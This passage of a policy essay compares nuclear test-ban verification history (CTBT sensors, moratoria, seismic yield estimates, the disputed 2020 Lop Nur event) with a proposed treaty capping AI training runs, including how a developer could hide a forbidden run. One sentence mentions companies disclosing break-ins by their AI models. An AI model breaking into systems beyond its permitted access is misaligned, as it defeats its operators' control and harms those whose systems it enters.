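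Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, conclude that the verification talks between 1982 and 1990 produced new procedures, changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and set useful precedents for further limits. They also find that people misused technical arguments for political purposes. Both governments ratified the treaty in 1990, with a new protocol that provided for measurements at each other's test sites.

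In this case the limit came first by 14 years. The superpowers accepted a cap they could check only roughly, lived with the accusations that followed, and improved the checks once relations were better. Washington and Beijing could do the same with a cap on training runs, which would reverse the order an Off Switch implies. That approach would bring years of suspicion, and an uncertain estimate could do more damage if the forbidden activity were as dangerous as MIRI believes.

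### A network in Vienna without a treaty in force

The states that had signed the CTBT created its Preparatory Commission in November 1996, and the secretariat began work in Vienna the following March. The treaty lists the monitoring stations and requires the verification system to be ready when the treaty takes effect. The staff could build from that detailed list and from a design that scientists had tested for years.

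The commission certified its first facilities in 2000 and its 300th in 2019. The few that remained posed the hardest logistical and political problems, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*. By the end of 2025, the total had risen to only 307. The table breaks down that total using CTBTO figures.

| Type of facility | Certified | Planned |
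|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 45 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | 110 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic stations, for sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations, for very low sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide stations, for radioactive particles and gases | 73 | 80 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 307 | 337 |

On 5 October 2026 the commission certified an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, which should bring the total to at least 308. A team carried about eight tons of equipment there by ship and crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. It was the last infrasound station the United States had promised to provide, and its certification came 30 years after the country signed the treaty, which it has never ratified.

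A certified station may still be out of order. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified at the end of 2025, but part of the one at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, needed a new section of undersea cable. The system achieved full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time only after that repair in 2026, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. Much of the equipment elsewhere is also reaching the end of its life. In 2025 the commission was replacing or had replaced major components in 62 projects, so a network built decades before a ban takes effect has to be partly rebuilt in the meantime.

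#### Who pays and who gets the data

The signatories' yearly dues funded budgets of about $139 million in both 2025 and 2026, counting one euro as one dollar, as the commission does. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84 per cent of that year's dues, down from roughly 95 per cent at the end of 2024. Countries that host auxiliary seismic stations have to pay to run them. Several poorer hosts have struggled to cover this expense, so the European Union and a few other donors contribute.

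Stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes them and passes both the raw data and its analysis to the signatories. Governments can therefore check what a station recorded without taking the word of a rival or the Vienna staff. By the end of 2025, 22 countries also had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings, which gives governments a reason to keep paying even if they have lost interest in the treaty.

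China has signed but not ratified the treaty, and it hosts stations too. The commission certified a Chinese infrasound station in 2025 and was renewing equipment at two Chinese seismic stations. So the two countries that would have to build an Off Switch already support the same monitoring network, for a treaty that neither has ratified. But seismic stations reveal far less about their host country than a monitor in a data centre would.

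Dahlman warns that a monitoring system defined by treaty, with a fixed list of stations, may become obsolete. He reports that academic seismologists have built many stations of equal quality since the list was fixed, and that in a given area these can help to detect far more than the official network alone. AI hardware changes much faster than seismometers, so a treaty that listed approved monitoring devices could be out of date before the parties had installed them.

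The seismic design for the Vienna monitoring system was almost 20 years old when construction began. But governments paid for a permanent worldwide network only after they had agreed on the text of a ban.

### Russia after 2023

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty, putting itself in the same legal position as the United States and China. This raised the number of ratifications the treaty still needed from eight to nine. Russia remained a signatory, and the daily work of monitoring changed little.

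In 2025 the commission trained Russian station operators at Dubna, near Moscow. It was also renewing equipment at a seismic station in Norilsk and at two radionuclide stations elsewhere in Russia, and it made an urgent purchase for a third radionuclide station. Russia was at war in Ukraine at the time and had no public INCSEA review with the United States. A technical arrangement with many members seems to have survived better than a bilateral meeting between admirals, perhaps because no single government can cancel it.

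The network still depends on its host countries' cooperation. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data for a time, and a deputy foreign minister said sharing the data was voluntary. Only 50 of the 89 host countries have signed agreements with the commission on the legal status of its facilities, and 42 of those agreements are in force. An AI monitoring system that ran on the same provisional basis could also stop sending data just when other governments most wanted it.

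### What waits for entry into force

On-site inspections cannot take place yet because the treaty's Executive Council, which would consider complaints and inspection requests, does not exist. Until it does, governments must also decide for themselves what a suspicious signal means.

The commission's 2026 field exercise was to run from 10 October to 20 November in Namibia's Erongo Region, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Signatory states nominated "surrogate inspectors", who would set up a base in Swakopmund and search a designated area. Earlier exercises took place in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

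The treaty also settles the question the experts left open in 1958. A party can request an inspection, but at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve it. This is a compromise between the automatic inspections the West wanted and the veto Moscow wanted. Diplomats took 38 years to reach it, and nobody has used it yet.

Sensors have thus advanced further than inspections. The same was true in 1960, when the superpowers differed by six on the number of control posts but could not agree on inspections at all. Governments preparing an Off Switch should expect the same imbalance, and could probably agree on chip records and remote monitoring long before they let foreign inspectors into a data centre at short notice.

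Exercises can show whether the inspectors' equipment works in a desert and whether the team can find evidence in time, but they cannot test the hardest part of an inspection, which is dealing with an unwilling host that has something to hide. Namibia had invited the surrogate inspectors and had nothing to hide from them.

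## Whether preparation was easier to agree than a halt

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow agreed fastest on measures that did not require foreign inspectors, and one of those measures was a halt. This pattern fits the Cold War record better than the assumption, made by supporters of an Off Switch, that rivals who refuse to stop an activity may still agree to prepare to stop it.

The table follows each arrangement from the first serious proposal to the date it took effect. The last column matters because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, while a president can make lesser agreements without it. The test-ban dates and votes come from the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a briefing for members of Congress.

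| Arrangement | First serious proposal | Took effect | Time | What each party gave up | Senate consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1958; as a separate offer, December 1962 | August 1963 | 5 years, or 8 months | Nothing military | Not needed |
| INCSEA | Spring 1968 | May 1972 | 4 years | Freedom to harass ships and aircraft | Not needed |
| Partial test ban | 1954; without underground tests, 1959 | October 1963 | 9 years, or 4 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | 80–19 in 1963 |
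| Threshold treaty | 1974 | December 1990 | 16 years | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | 98–0 in 1990 |
| CTBT | 1954 | Not in force | 72 years so far | All nuclear explosions | Rejected 48–51 in 1999 |

In 1954, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear explosions. Kennedy traced the 1963 test-ban treaty to a narrower offer Eisenhower made in 1959.

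Whether preparation was agreed faster than a halt depends on when one starts counting. The hotline took eight months from Washington's separate offer, but five years from the first attempt. The partial test ban was slow overall, but its final talks took only three weeks. They opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and produced a signed treaty on 5 August, less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. INCSEA took four years to negotiate, although it demanded much less of the two militaries than the test ban did.

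The fairest comparison is the summer of 1963, when the same leaders were considering several measures at once. They accepted the hotline and a halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections they could not agree on. The governments therefore found it easier to give up a whole class of weapons tests than to agree on the preparations for verifying a wider ban.

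The Off Switch may be hard to agree even before anyone asks for a halt, because it would involve inspecting data centres, and Washington and Moscow could not agree on similar on-site inspections for a nuclear test ban in 1963.

The Senate approved the partial test ban just seven weeks after it was signed. Experts wrote the 1974 threshold treaty in about a month, but the United States later insisted on renegotiating its verification terms before the Senate voted on it. Signing an AI agreement quickly could likewise leave the hardest negotiations for later.

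### Low cost, narrow scope and a recent fright

The hotline took nothing from either military, but that alone cannot explain why the two governments agreed to it. A link would have taken nothing from them in 1958 either, when a proposal for one failed, or in early 1962, when Moscow would not separate it from general disarmament. The partial test ban did require a military sacrifice. The US military chiefs concluded that without tests in the atmosphere, the United States could not overtake the probable Soviet lead in very large bombs. They also expected the Soviet Union to catch up in small ones by testing underground. They supported the treaty anyway, partly because they hoped it would divide Moscow from Beijing.

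More of the cases fit the explanation that narrow agreements were easier to reach. Negotiators settled each one after setting aside the part that had blocked it. They separated the hotline from disarmament, dropped fixed distances between ships from INCSEA, and left underground tests out of the test ban. Such omissions can have serious drawbacks. According to the National Security Archive, the partial ban ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests but furthered their arms race by making underground tests routine. An AI agreement that covered only the largest training runs might be quick to negotiate for the same reason, but developers could move their effort into whatever it left out.

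The Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the agreements of 1963. It led Kennedy to push harder for a test ban and made Moscow more willing to accept the hotline as a separate measure. But it did not produce a comprehensive test ban, and the Incidents at Sea agreement followed years of separate incidents rather than a single crisis.

Disasters elsewhere have had equally mixed results. The Option Space, a newsletter on what "warning shots" might do for AI policy, compares several. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 alarmed governments around the world but led to no treaty, because the harm stayed in one country. After the Chernobyl reactor explosion spread fallout across Europe in 1986, states agreed on two binding conventions within five months. The IAEA already existed, with the Soviet Union as a member and staff who could draft the texts. The Fukushima accident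 in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and the IAEA was still in place, but governments produced only a non-binding plan.

The Option Space concludes that AI governance needs institutions and political support before a crisis. This seems sensible, but its author chose well-known cases that each had several favourable conditions, so they cannot show which mattered most. The Chernobyl conventions covered early warning and emergency help but did not oblige anyone to shut down a reactor. The 1987 Montreal Protocol did limit ozone-depleting chemicals, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. By then, however, the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for them, whereas AI companies have no obvious substitute for training better models.

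The AI incident channel fits this history reasonably well, because it followed the American companies' disclosures of break-ins by their models and provides only for messages. But the break-ins may have contributed little to its creation, since Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold talks.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments have also stopped testing without a treaty, through moratoria. A moratorium binds a state politically but not legally, as Cleobury explains in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024). It is the quickest kind of halt to arrange because nobody has to negotiate a text or win a vote.

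On 22 August 1958, the day after the Geneva experts finished their report on monitoring, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. Both sides hurried to test before the deadline, and the United States carried out more than 30 tests in Nevada that autumn. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November and then stopped too. The halt came about ten weeks after the offer, less time than the superpowers needed for the hotline.

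The test moratorium had no control posts, no inspectors and no agreed definition of a test. While it was in force, American scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments with nuclear yields below that of a pound of TNT, which the government did not count as weapons tests. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

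On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Moscow announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size took months to prepare. The Soviet Union broke no treaty, but Kennedy felt deceived, and he said the following March that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

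The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the Soviet Union's return to testing, but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union had prepared in secret, which gave it a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing.

Even the control posts the experts had designed would not have prevented this, because seismometers detect explosions, not preparations. Cleobury makes the same criticism of moratoria today, arguing that a country could keep its promise while secretly building up the ability to break it. An AI company could do so during a halt by collecting data, improving its algorithms and installing chips. A register of chips might reveal some of this work, but it would not reveal better algorithms.

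### The Soviet pause of 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the pause several times, once in a televised speech about the Chernobyl disaster.

Ronald Reagan's government refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, that nobody could adequately verify a ban, and that American weapons still needed testing. The United States tested more than 20 times during the pause. Moscow warned that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. That test took place on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing later that month.

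The pause lasted almost 19 months, and the United States did not match it. The pause did allow American seismologists to set up their stations in Kazakhstan, so the restraint came before the monitoring, as it had with the 1974 cap. A Chinese or American pause in AI training might also lead to monitoring if the government that paused wanted to prove it had done so. The other government could keep training, as the United States kept testing.

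### The American moratorium since 1992

A second unilateral Soviet halt had more effect. Protesters in Kazakhstan pressed Moscow to close the test site near Semipalatinsk, and in October 1991 the Soviet Union announced a one-year moratorium. Campaigners in the United States then persuaded a bipartisan group in Congress to propose a US moratorium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025).

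Congress put a nine-month moratorium on nuclear testing into a spending law. President George H. W. Bush objected strongly but signed the law in October 1992 and vowed to get the moratorium repealed. He lost the election a month later. The last American test was on 23 September, and workers in Nevada had almost finished preparing another, called Icecap, which never went ahead. Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993.

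The Arms Control Association campaigns for the test ban, so it has a reason to stress the protesters' role. The end of the Cold War probably mattered at least as much, since Gorbachev's similar offer had failed six years earlier. Congress imposed this halt by law, which took only ordinary majorities, whereas a treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate.

The 1992 law also barred American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India's tests in May 1998 lifted that bar, but the United States still did not test. By then it had less need to, because it had already carried out 1,030 tests, against China's 45, and was funding computer simulation and experiments without nuclear explosions. Lynn Rusten argues that the United States and Russia would lose most if testing resumed, because other states could then gather data to match theirs (Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium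 on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*).

Stopping nuclear tests froze much of the leaders' advantage in knowledge, whereas under the AI cap discussed earlier, a country that was behind could train up to the limit and erase the American lead. China accepted this disadvantage, but only after completing a series of tests that ended in July 1996. A country behind in AI might similarly ask for time to finish its current training runs before joining a halt.

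#### Trump's statement of October 2025

At the end of October 2025, hours before a meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said within days that the order did not include nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin ordered his military to draw up options for Russian tests, and his spokesman said Russia would test if the United States did.

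In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a small, concealed nuclear test in June 2020. China called this an outright lie. The treaty organisation's sensors had picked up two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test, but they were too weak for analysts to identify the cause. An on-site inspection might help settle such a dispute, but it is not yet possible.

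American officials have since sent conflicting signals. In February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States "will return to testing", though not with huge explosions in the atmosphere (ARY News, *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*). In May Wright again said explosive tests were unnecessary, though he acknowledged that the president could order them (Salem, 2026, *Wright*). In August Yeaw said the suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations.

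The moratorium has held so far. The United States had not resumed nuclear testing by late September 2026, eleven months after Trump's post, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. That month Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing in October for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites. If the two governments agree, a quarrel over whether one of them had broken the halt will have led them to improve their ability to check on each other, long after the halt began.

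### The safeguards of 1963

When the American military considered the partial test ban in 1963, it had in mind the Soviet Union's surprise resumption of nuclear testing two years earlier. In their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that Moscow might abruptly abandon the treaty and begin a full series of atmospheric tests.

The Chiefs set conditions for accepting any such ban. The Soviet Union must not hold, or be able to gain, an important technical advantage that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance. The United States must also be able to leave without much delay. If the treaty failed either of the first two conditions, it must offer compensating advantages elsewhere. The final text allowed withdrawal on 90 days' notice, which satisfied the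 Chiefs.

They also asked for four safeguards, all of them things the United States could do on its own while keeping to the treaty:

1. It would run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests.
2. It would keep its weapons laboratories modern enough to attract and retain good scientists.
3. It would maintain the facilities to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required them or the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty.
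4. It would improve its ability to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

They worried most that relief in the West, which they called euphoria, would weaken its willingness to pay for defence. The safeguards were meant to keep funding and staff in place. Kennedy promised the safeguards in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 10 September 1963. His assurances won over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, whose support helped win over the Senate.

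The Joint Chiefs accepted the 1963 test ban because they could prepare to resume testing. Supporters of an Off Switch instead propose equipment that would make it easier to stop AI training. The 1963 debate suggests that a military asked to approve an AI halt would also want to know how fast it could start training again.

Readiness to resume atmospheric tests had helped to win consent for the ban, but the government gave it up once it was no longer worth the money. In 1976 President Gerald Ford reduced this readiness, the third safeguard, to a "basic capability", because underground tests had proved more useful than expected and keeping crews ready for atmospheric ones was expensive. Congress forbade spending on that capability in 1993, when the American halt to atmospheric tests had lasted 30 years.

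The United States has kept the ability to resume underground nuclear tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, a fully instrumented test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare, though a very simple one for political purposes might take as little as six months.

AI training could restart much faster. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so they can continue an interrupted run from the latest copy, and the chips might have been serving customers during a halt. A quick restart would reassure a government that feared being left behind, but give its rival less warning. Ninety days' notice was a reasonable delay in 1963, but a developer with a hundred thousand chips of the kind described earlier could complete nine training runs of 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

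The early draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a government that found one would have to stop it. The run could resume only with approval from an international agency. The Chiefs of 1963 would be very unlikely to have accepted that, because it takes the decision to restart away from the country. MIRI has a reason for the rule if one training run could kill everyone, since a country's freedom to restart would then be the danger. Governments that do not share this fear will probably ask for something closer to the 1963 safeguards.

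### The Senate's vote in 1999 and the money for sensors

Clinton attached six safeguards to the CTBT, including continued work on the stockpile and the right to withdraw if the weapons needed testing. As in 1963, the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on those terms, but this time the Senate rejected it. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, leaving it 19 votes short of the number it needed.

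Opponents of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests, or that it could detect every violation. The simulation programme and the monitoring network were both unfinished. The debate was also short and highly partisan. More sensors would not have answered every objection, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size and some are too small to detect from a distance. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* still called such a ban unverifiable years later.

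Even so, Congress did not cut the money for the sensors. A few senior aides to Republican senators tried to remove it, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Funding Remains in U.S. Budget*. The money had come closer to being lost in September 1998, when the Senate voted 49–44 to restore $28.9 million that a subcommittee had cut. Opponents of the treaty noted at the time that 49 votes were far fewer than the 67 it would need.

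George W. Bush's government opposed the treaty and stopped paying for work on inspections in August 2001, but it kept supporting the sensors. In the 2005 budget year the United States gave the commission $19 million, more than any other country, although Congress cut the next contribution by nearly $5 million. In 2017 two Republicans introduced a bill to end American funding for the commission, except for its monitoring system (Arms Control Association's *Republicans Seek to Cut CTBTO Funds* (2017)).

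American self-interest explains much of this, as it did the Vela programme. The United States has better instruments of its own, but it keeps their data secret, so they rarely help much in a public dispute, as the Stimson Center points out. All member governments, by contrast, can examine the Vienna recordings.

The sensors succeeded as preparation. They outlasted the defeat of the treaty they were built for, and a future Senate could not object that they existed only on paper. Inspections did worse because they were the first to lose American funding.

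The evidence that the sensors became a substitute for the ban is weaker. Senators could vote for monitoring and against the treaty, and 27 years have passed without a second vote on it. But the unfinished network was one of the arguments against ratification in 1999, so leaving it unbuilt was unlikely to win the treaty more votes. Republican opposition better explains the delay. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never brought the treaty to a vote.

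Congress stopped American nuclear testing in 1992, four years before the test-ban treaty opened for signature and five before the staff in Vienna began work, so the treaty's sensors did not cause the halt. Likewise, a Congress that disliked the idea of an AI halt might pay for chip monitoring for years for security reasons, and the monitoring alone would not bring a halt closer.

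## Detecting an underground test and detecting a training run

Congress kept paying for test-ban sensors partly because they work. An underground nuclear explosion produces seismic waves that instruments in other countries can recognise. A training run turns electricity into heat, but so does every other use of the same chips. Governments have ways to find large data centres and count chips, but no established way to tell from outside whether those chips are training a forbidden model.

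### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An underground nuclear explosion pushes on the surrounding rock about equally in every direction. This produces mostly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the ground at right angles to their path. Compressional waves travel faster and reach a station first, so seismologists call them P waves, for primary, and call shear waves S waves, for secondary.

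Analysts first rule out seismic events that are too deep to be nuclear tests or in implausible places for one. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress, reported in 1988 that this eliminated more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union. For the rest, they compare different kinds of waves. A shallow earthquake sends stronger waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion with equally strong P waves. Surface waves from small events may be too weak to measure, so analysts also compare high-frequency P and S waves at stations within about 1,600 kilometres. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), this second comparison can identify explosions as small as a few tons in broad regions of the world.

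Smaller events are harder to identify, partly because there are so many of them. About 21 a day exceed magnitude 4 worldwide, and the number grows about tenfold with each one-point drop in magnitude. Mine blasts are especially easy to confuse with nuclear tests because chemical explosions also produce mostly P waves. Miners usually fire their charges about a fifth of a second apart, which leaves a recognisable pattern, but they can also fire them all at once. Mine blasts hardly matter for identifying tests above one kiloton. The Office of Technology Assessment found that industrial explosions of one to ten kilotons happened less than once a year.

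### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists express the strength of P waves as a body-wave magnitude, mb. One extra unit means waves ten times larger. They estimate the size of a nuclear explosion from past tests with this relation, in which Y is the yield in kilotons:

mb = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The National Research Council uses b = 0.75 for most tests above about one kiloton. The value of a depends mainly on how well the rock beneath a test site carries P waves. It is 4.45 for eastern Kazakhstan and China's Lop Nur test site, and 4.05 for Nevada.

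| Yield | mb in Kazakhstan or at Lop Nur | mb in Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 4.05 |
| 150 kilotons | 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 6.08 | 4.05 + 0.75 × 2.18 = 5.68 |

To get a yield from a magnitude, an analyst reverses the formula, so a small mistake in a becomes a large mistake in kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment put the difference between the Nevada and Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4 units. If an analyst overlooks a difference of 0.35, the estimated yield is too large by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.35/0.75, or about 2.9. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 440. (The formulas from Richards and Zavales give 470.)

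The difference arises mainly because the rock deep under Nevada is hotter than the rock under Kazakhstan and absorbs more of the P waves. More stations would not have corrected this error, because all of them would have received stronger waves from Kazakhstan. Random errors were much smaller. In Nevada, where analysts knew the geology, they could estimate the yield from P waves alone to within a factor of 1.45 about 95 per cent of the time. The two explosions that American and Soviet scientists measured together in 1988 helped confirm the size of the difference between the sites.

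### Muffling an explosion

A government could try to hide a test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method seismologists call decoupling. The pressure spreads over a larger area of wall, and if it is too weak to crush or crack the rock, the wall springs back and sends out much smaller waves. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that decoupling can make the signal 70 times smaller at low frequencies but only 7 to 10 times smaller at high ones. This is another reason to have stations close enough to record high frequencies.

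The type of rock also affects how much a cavity reduces a test's apparent yield. The largest reduction on record, a factor of 70, came from a cavity in salt (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). In harder rock, the National Research Council expected a factor of only 20 to 40.

*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation* (Kitov, 2026) estimates that a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres could muffle an explosion of roughly one kiloton enough to hide it. To dig a spherical cavity of that size, workers would have to remove about 33,500 cubic metres of rock and dispose of it without satellites revealing the work. Radioactive gas might also escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. The Office of Technology Assessment did not consider muffling credible above ten kilotons, because nobody could secretly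 build a cavity large and strong enough.

Muffling therefore helps most with small tests, which are also less useful. According to Liang's summary of the National Research Council's findings, tests below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs. Tests between 100 tons and one kiloton could help a country improve more advanced designs.

American scientists practise detecting this kind of cheating by imitating it. On 30 September 2026, they set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to get better at detecting muffled blasts, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (Singh, 2026).

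### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

The experiment addressed the kind of test that the United States accuses China of carrying out at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, made the accusation in Geneva on 6 February 2026 and said China had used decoupling to hide its testing. Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, and that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

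If 2.75 is a body-wave magnitude, the Lop Nur formula gives a yield of about 5 tons. But for events below magnitude 4, the National Research Council sets b at 1 instead of 0.75, because a government would probably bury such a small test deeper than the usual formula implies. Setting b at 1 gives about 20 tons. If China muffled the explosion in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be between 100 and 800 tons across both values of b. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, gave Brumfiel similar estimates of perhaps tens of tons without muffling, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it.

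The signal could also have been a small earthquake. Dando found that the balance of P and S waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and was recorded at a single station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

The CTBTO's two public statements are compatible. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the day of the alleged test, as quoted in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) from the Japanese research institute JIIA. On 17 February he said it had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. According to the CTBTO (2026), the network can identify explosions only from about 500 tonnes upwards, and these events were far smaller. The organisation's earlier statement puts 500 tonnes at about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. The locations Floyd gave are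 almost 60 kilometres apart, while Yeaw described a single explosion, but location estimates for such weak signals can be well off.

Kitov searched the network's recordings again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that match those of known events nearby. He found 30 possible events in the region for 21 to 23 June, 12 of them on the 22nd. Their timing suggested that most came from mining or other industry. His software made the list automatically, so an analyst would still have to check each event. He did not identify any of them as the alleged test. The network's routine catalogue lists only one event in the area on the 22nd. It came 80 minutes after the alleged test, and Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for that test.

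Satellite images did not settle the matter either, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. American officials may have secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to say whether they do.

The accusation might be true, but the public evidence does not prove it. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could look for a cavity, but only within an area of 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that size is about 36 kilometres across, so it could not contain both of Floyd's locations.

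### How much computing the draft treaty would forbid

Disputes like this arise only near the limit of what seismometers can detect. With AI training, even a serious violation could be just as hard to identify.

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. They count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. Developers rarely sustain that rate, so suppose each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

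A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, which could be 29,000 chips running for one day or any equivalent combination. The table also includes a run 100 times larger, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Size of run | Chip-days | With 16 chips | With 1,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
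| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | About 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |

Sixteen is the largest number of H100s that the draft would allow together outside a monitored site. They cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and its share of the servers, network and cooling could double that. A thousand chips would then need about 1.4 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of a thousand American homes. The largest AI data centres use close to a gigawatt, about 700 times as much. A developer could therefore use a thousand H100s to carry out a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month in a fairly ordinary commercial building.

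A very large data centre could also hide the same run by finishing it in an afternoon. A site with 100,000 busy chips performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP every day, and most of that might be serving customers. Industrial explosions the size of a one-kiloton test are rare, but lawful computing on the scale of a forbidden training run goes on all the time.

The proposed limit is low by the standards of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model.

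### What each kind of evidence can show

The table compares five sources of evidence. The ratings come from Barnett and colleagues, who graded the technology in 2025.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and power lines at large sites | Small sites, and what any site computes | Not rated separately for data centres |
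| Power use | Roughly how much computing a site could be doing, and whether it has stopped | The purpose of the computing | Not rated separately for data centres |
| Chip registers | How many chips each owner received | Diverted chips, and how owners use the rest | High for tracking shipments |
| Inspections | Whether the registered chips are where they should be | Past use, unless the site keeps reliable records | High |
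| Checks on workloads | Whether chips are training a model, and for how long | Work on chips that nobody has declared | Low for checks built into chips or software |

Power use is the closest equivalent to a seismic signal because a rival might be able to measure it without entering the building. Training on thousands of chips can make a site's power use rise and fall as the chips compute and exchange results in step. Permitted training causes the same pattern, though, and an owner could hide it with batteries or extra computation. The size of a run is also a total that has to be added up over time. A run on a thousand chips crosses 10²⁴ FLOP on its 29th day without any change in the chips or their power use.

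Outside estimates of a training run's computation would be prone to an error like the Nevada one. An H100 works about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and some developers keep their chips much busier than others. Even an analyst who knew the exact number of chips and the length of the run could easily misjudge the computation used by a factor of two or three.

Inspectors inside a data centre could learn much more. If a developer gave them the training code and copies of the model's weights saved during training, they could repeat a short part of the run and check that they got the same result. A match would help confirm that the developer had described the run honestly. It would not rule out a second run on other chips, so inspectors would also need to account for every chip at the site.

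### How ready the methods are

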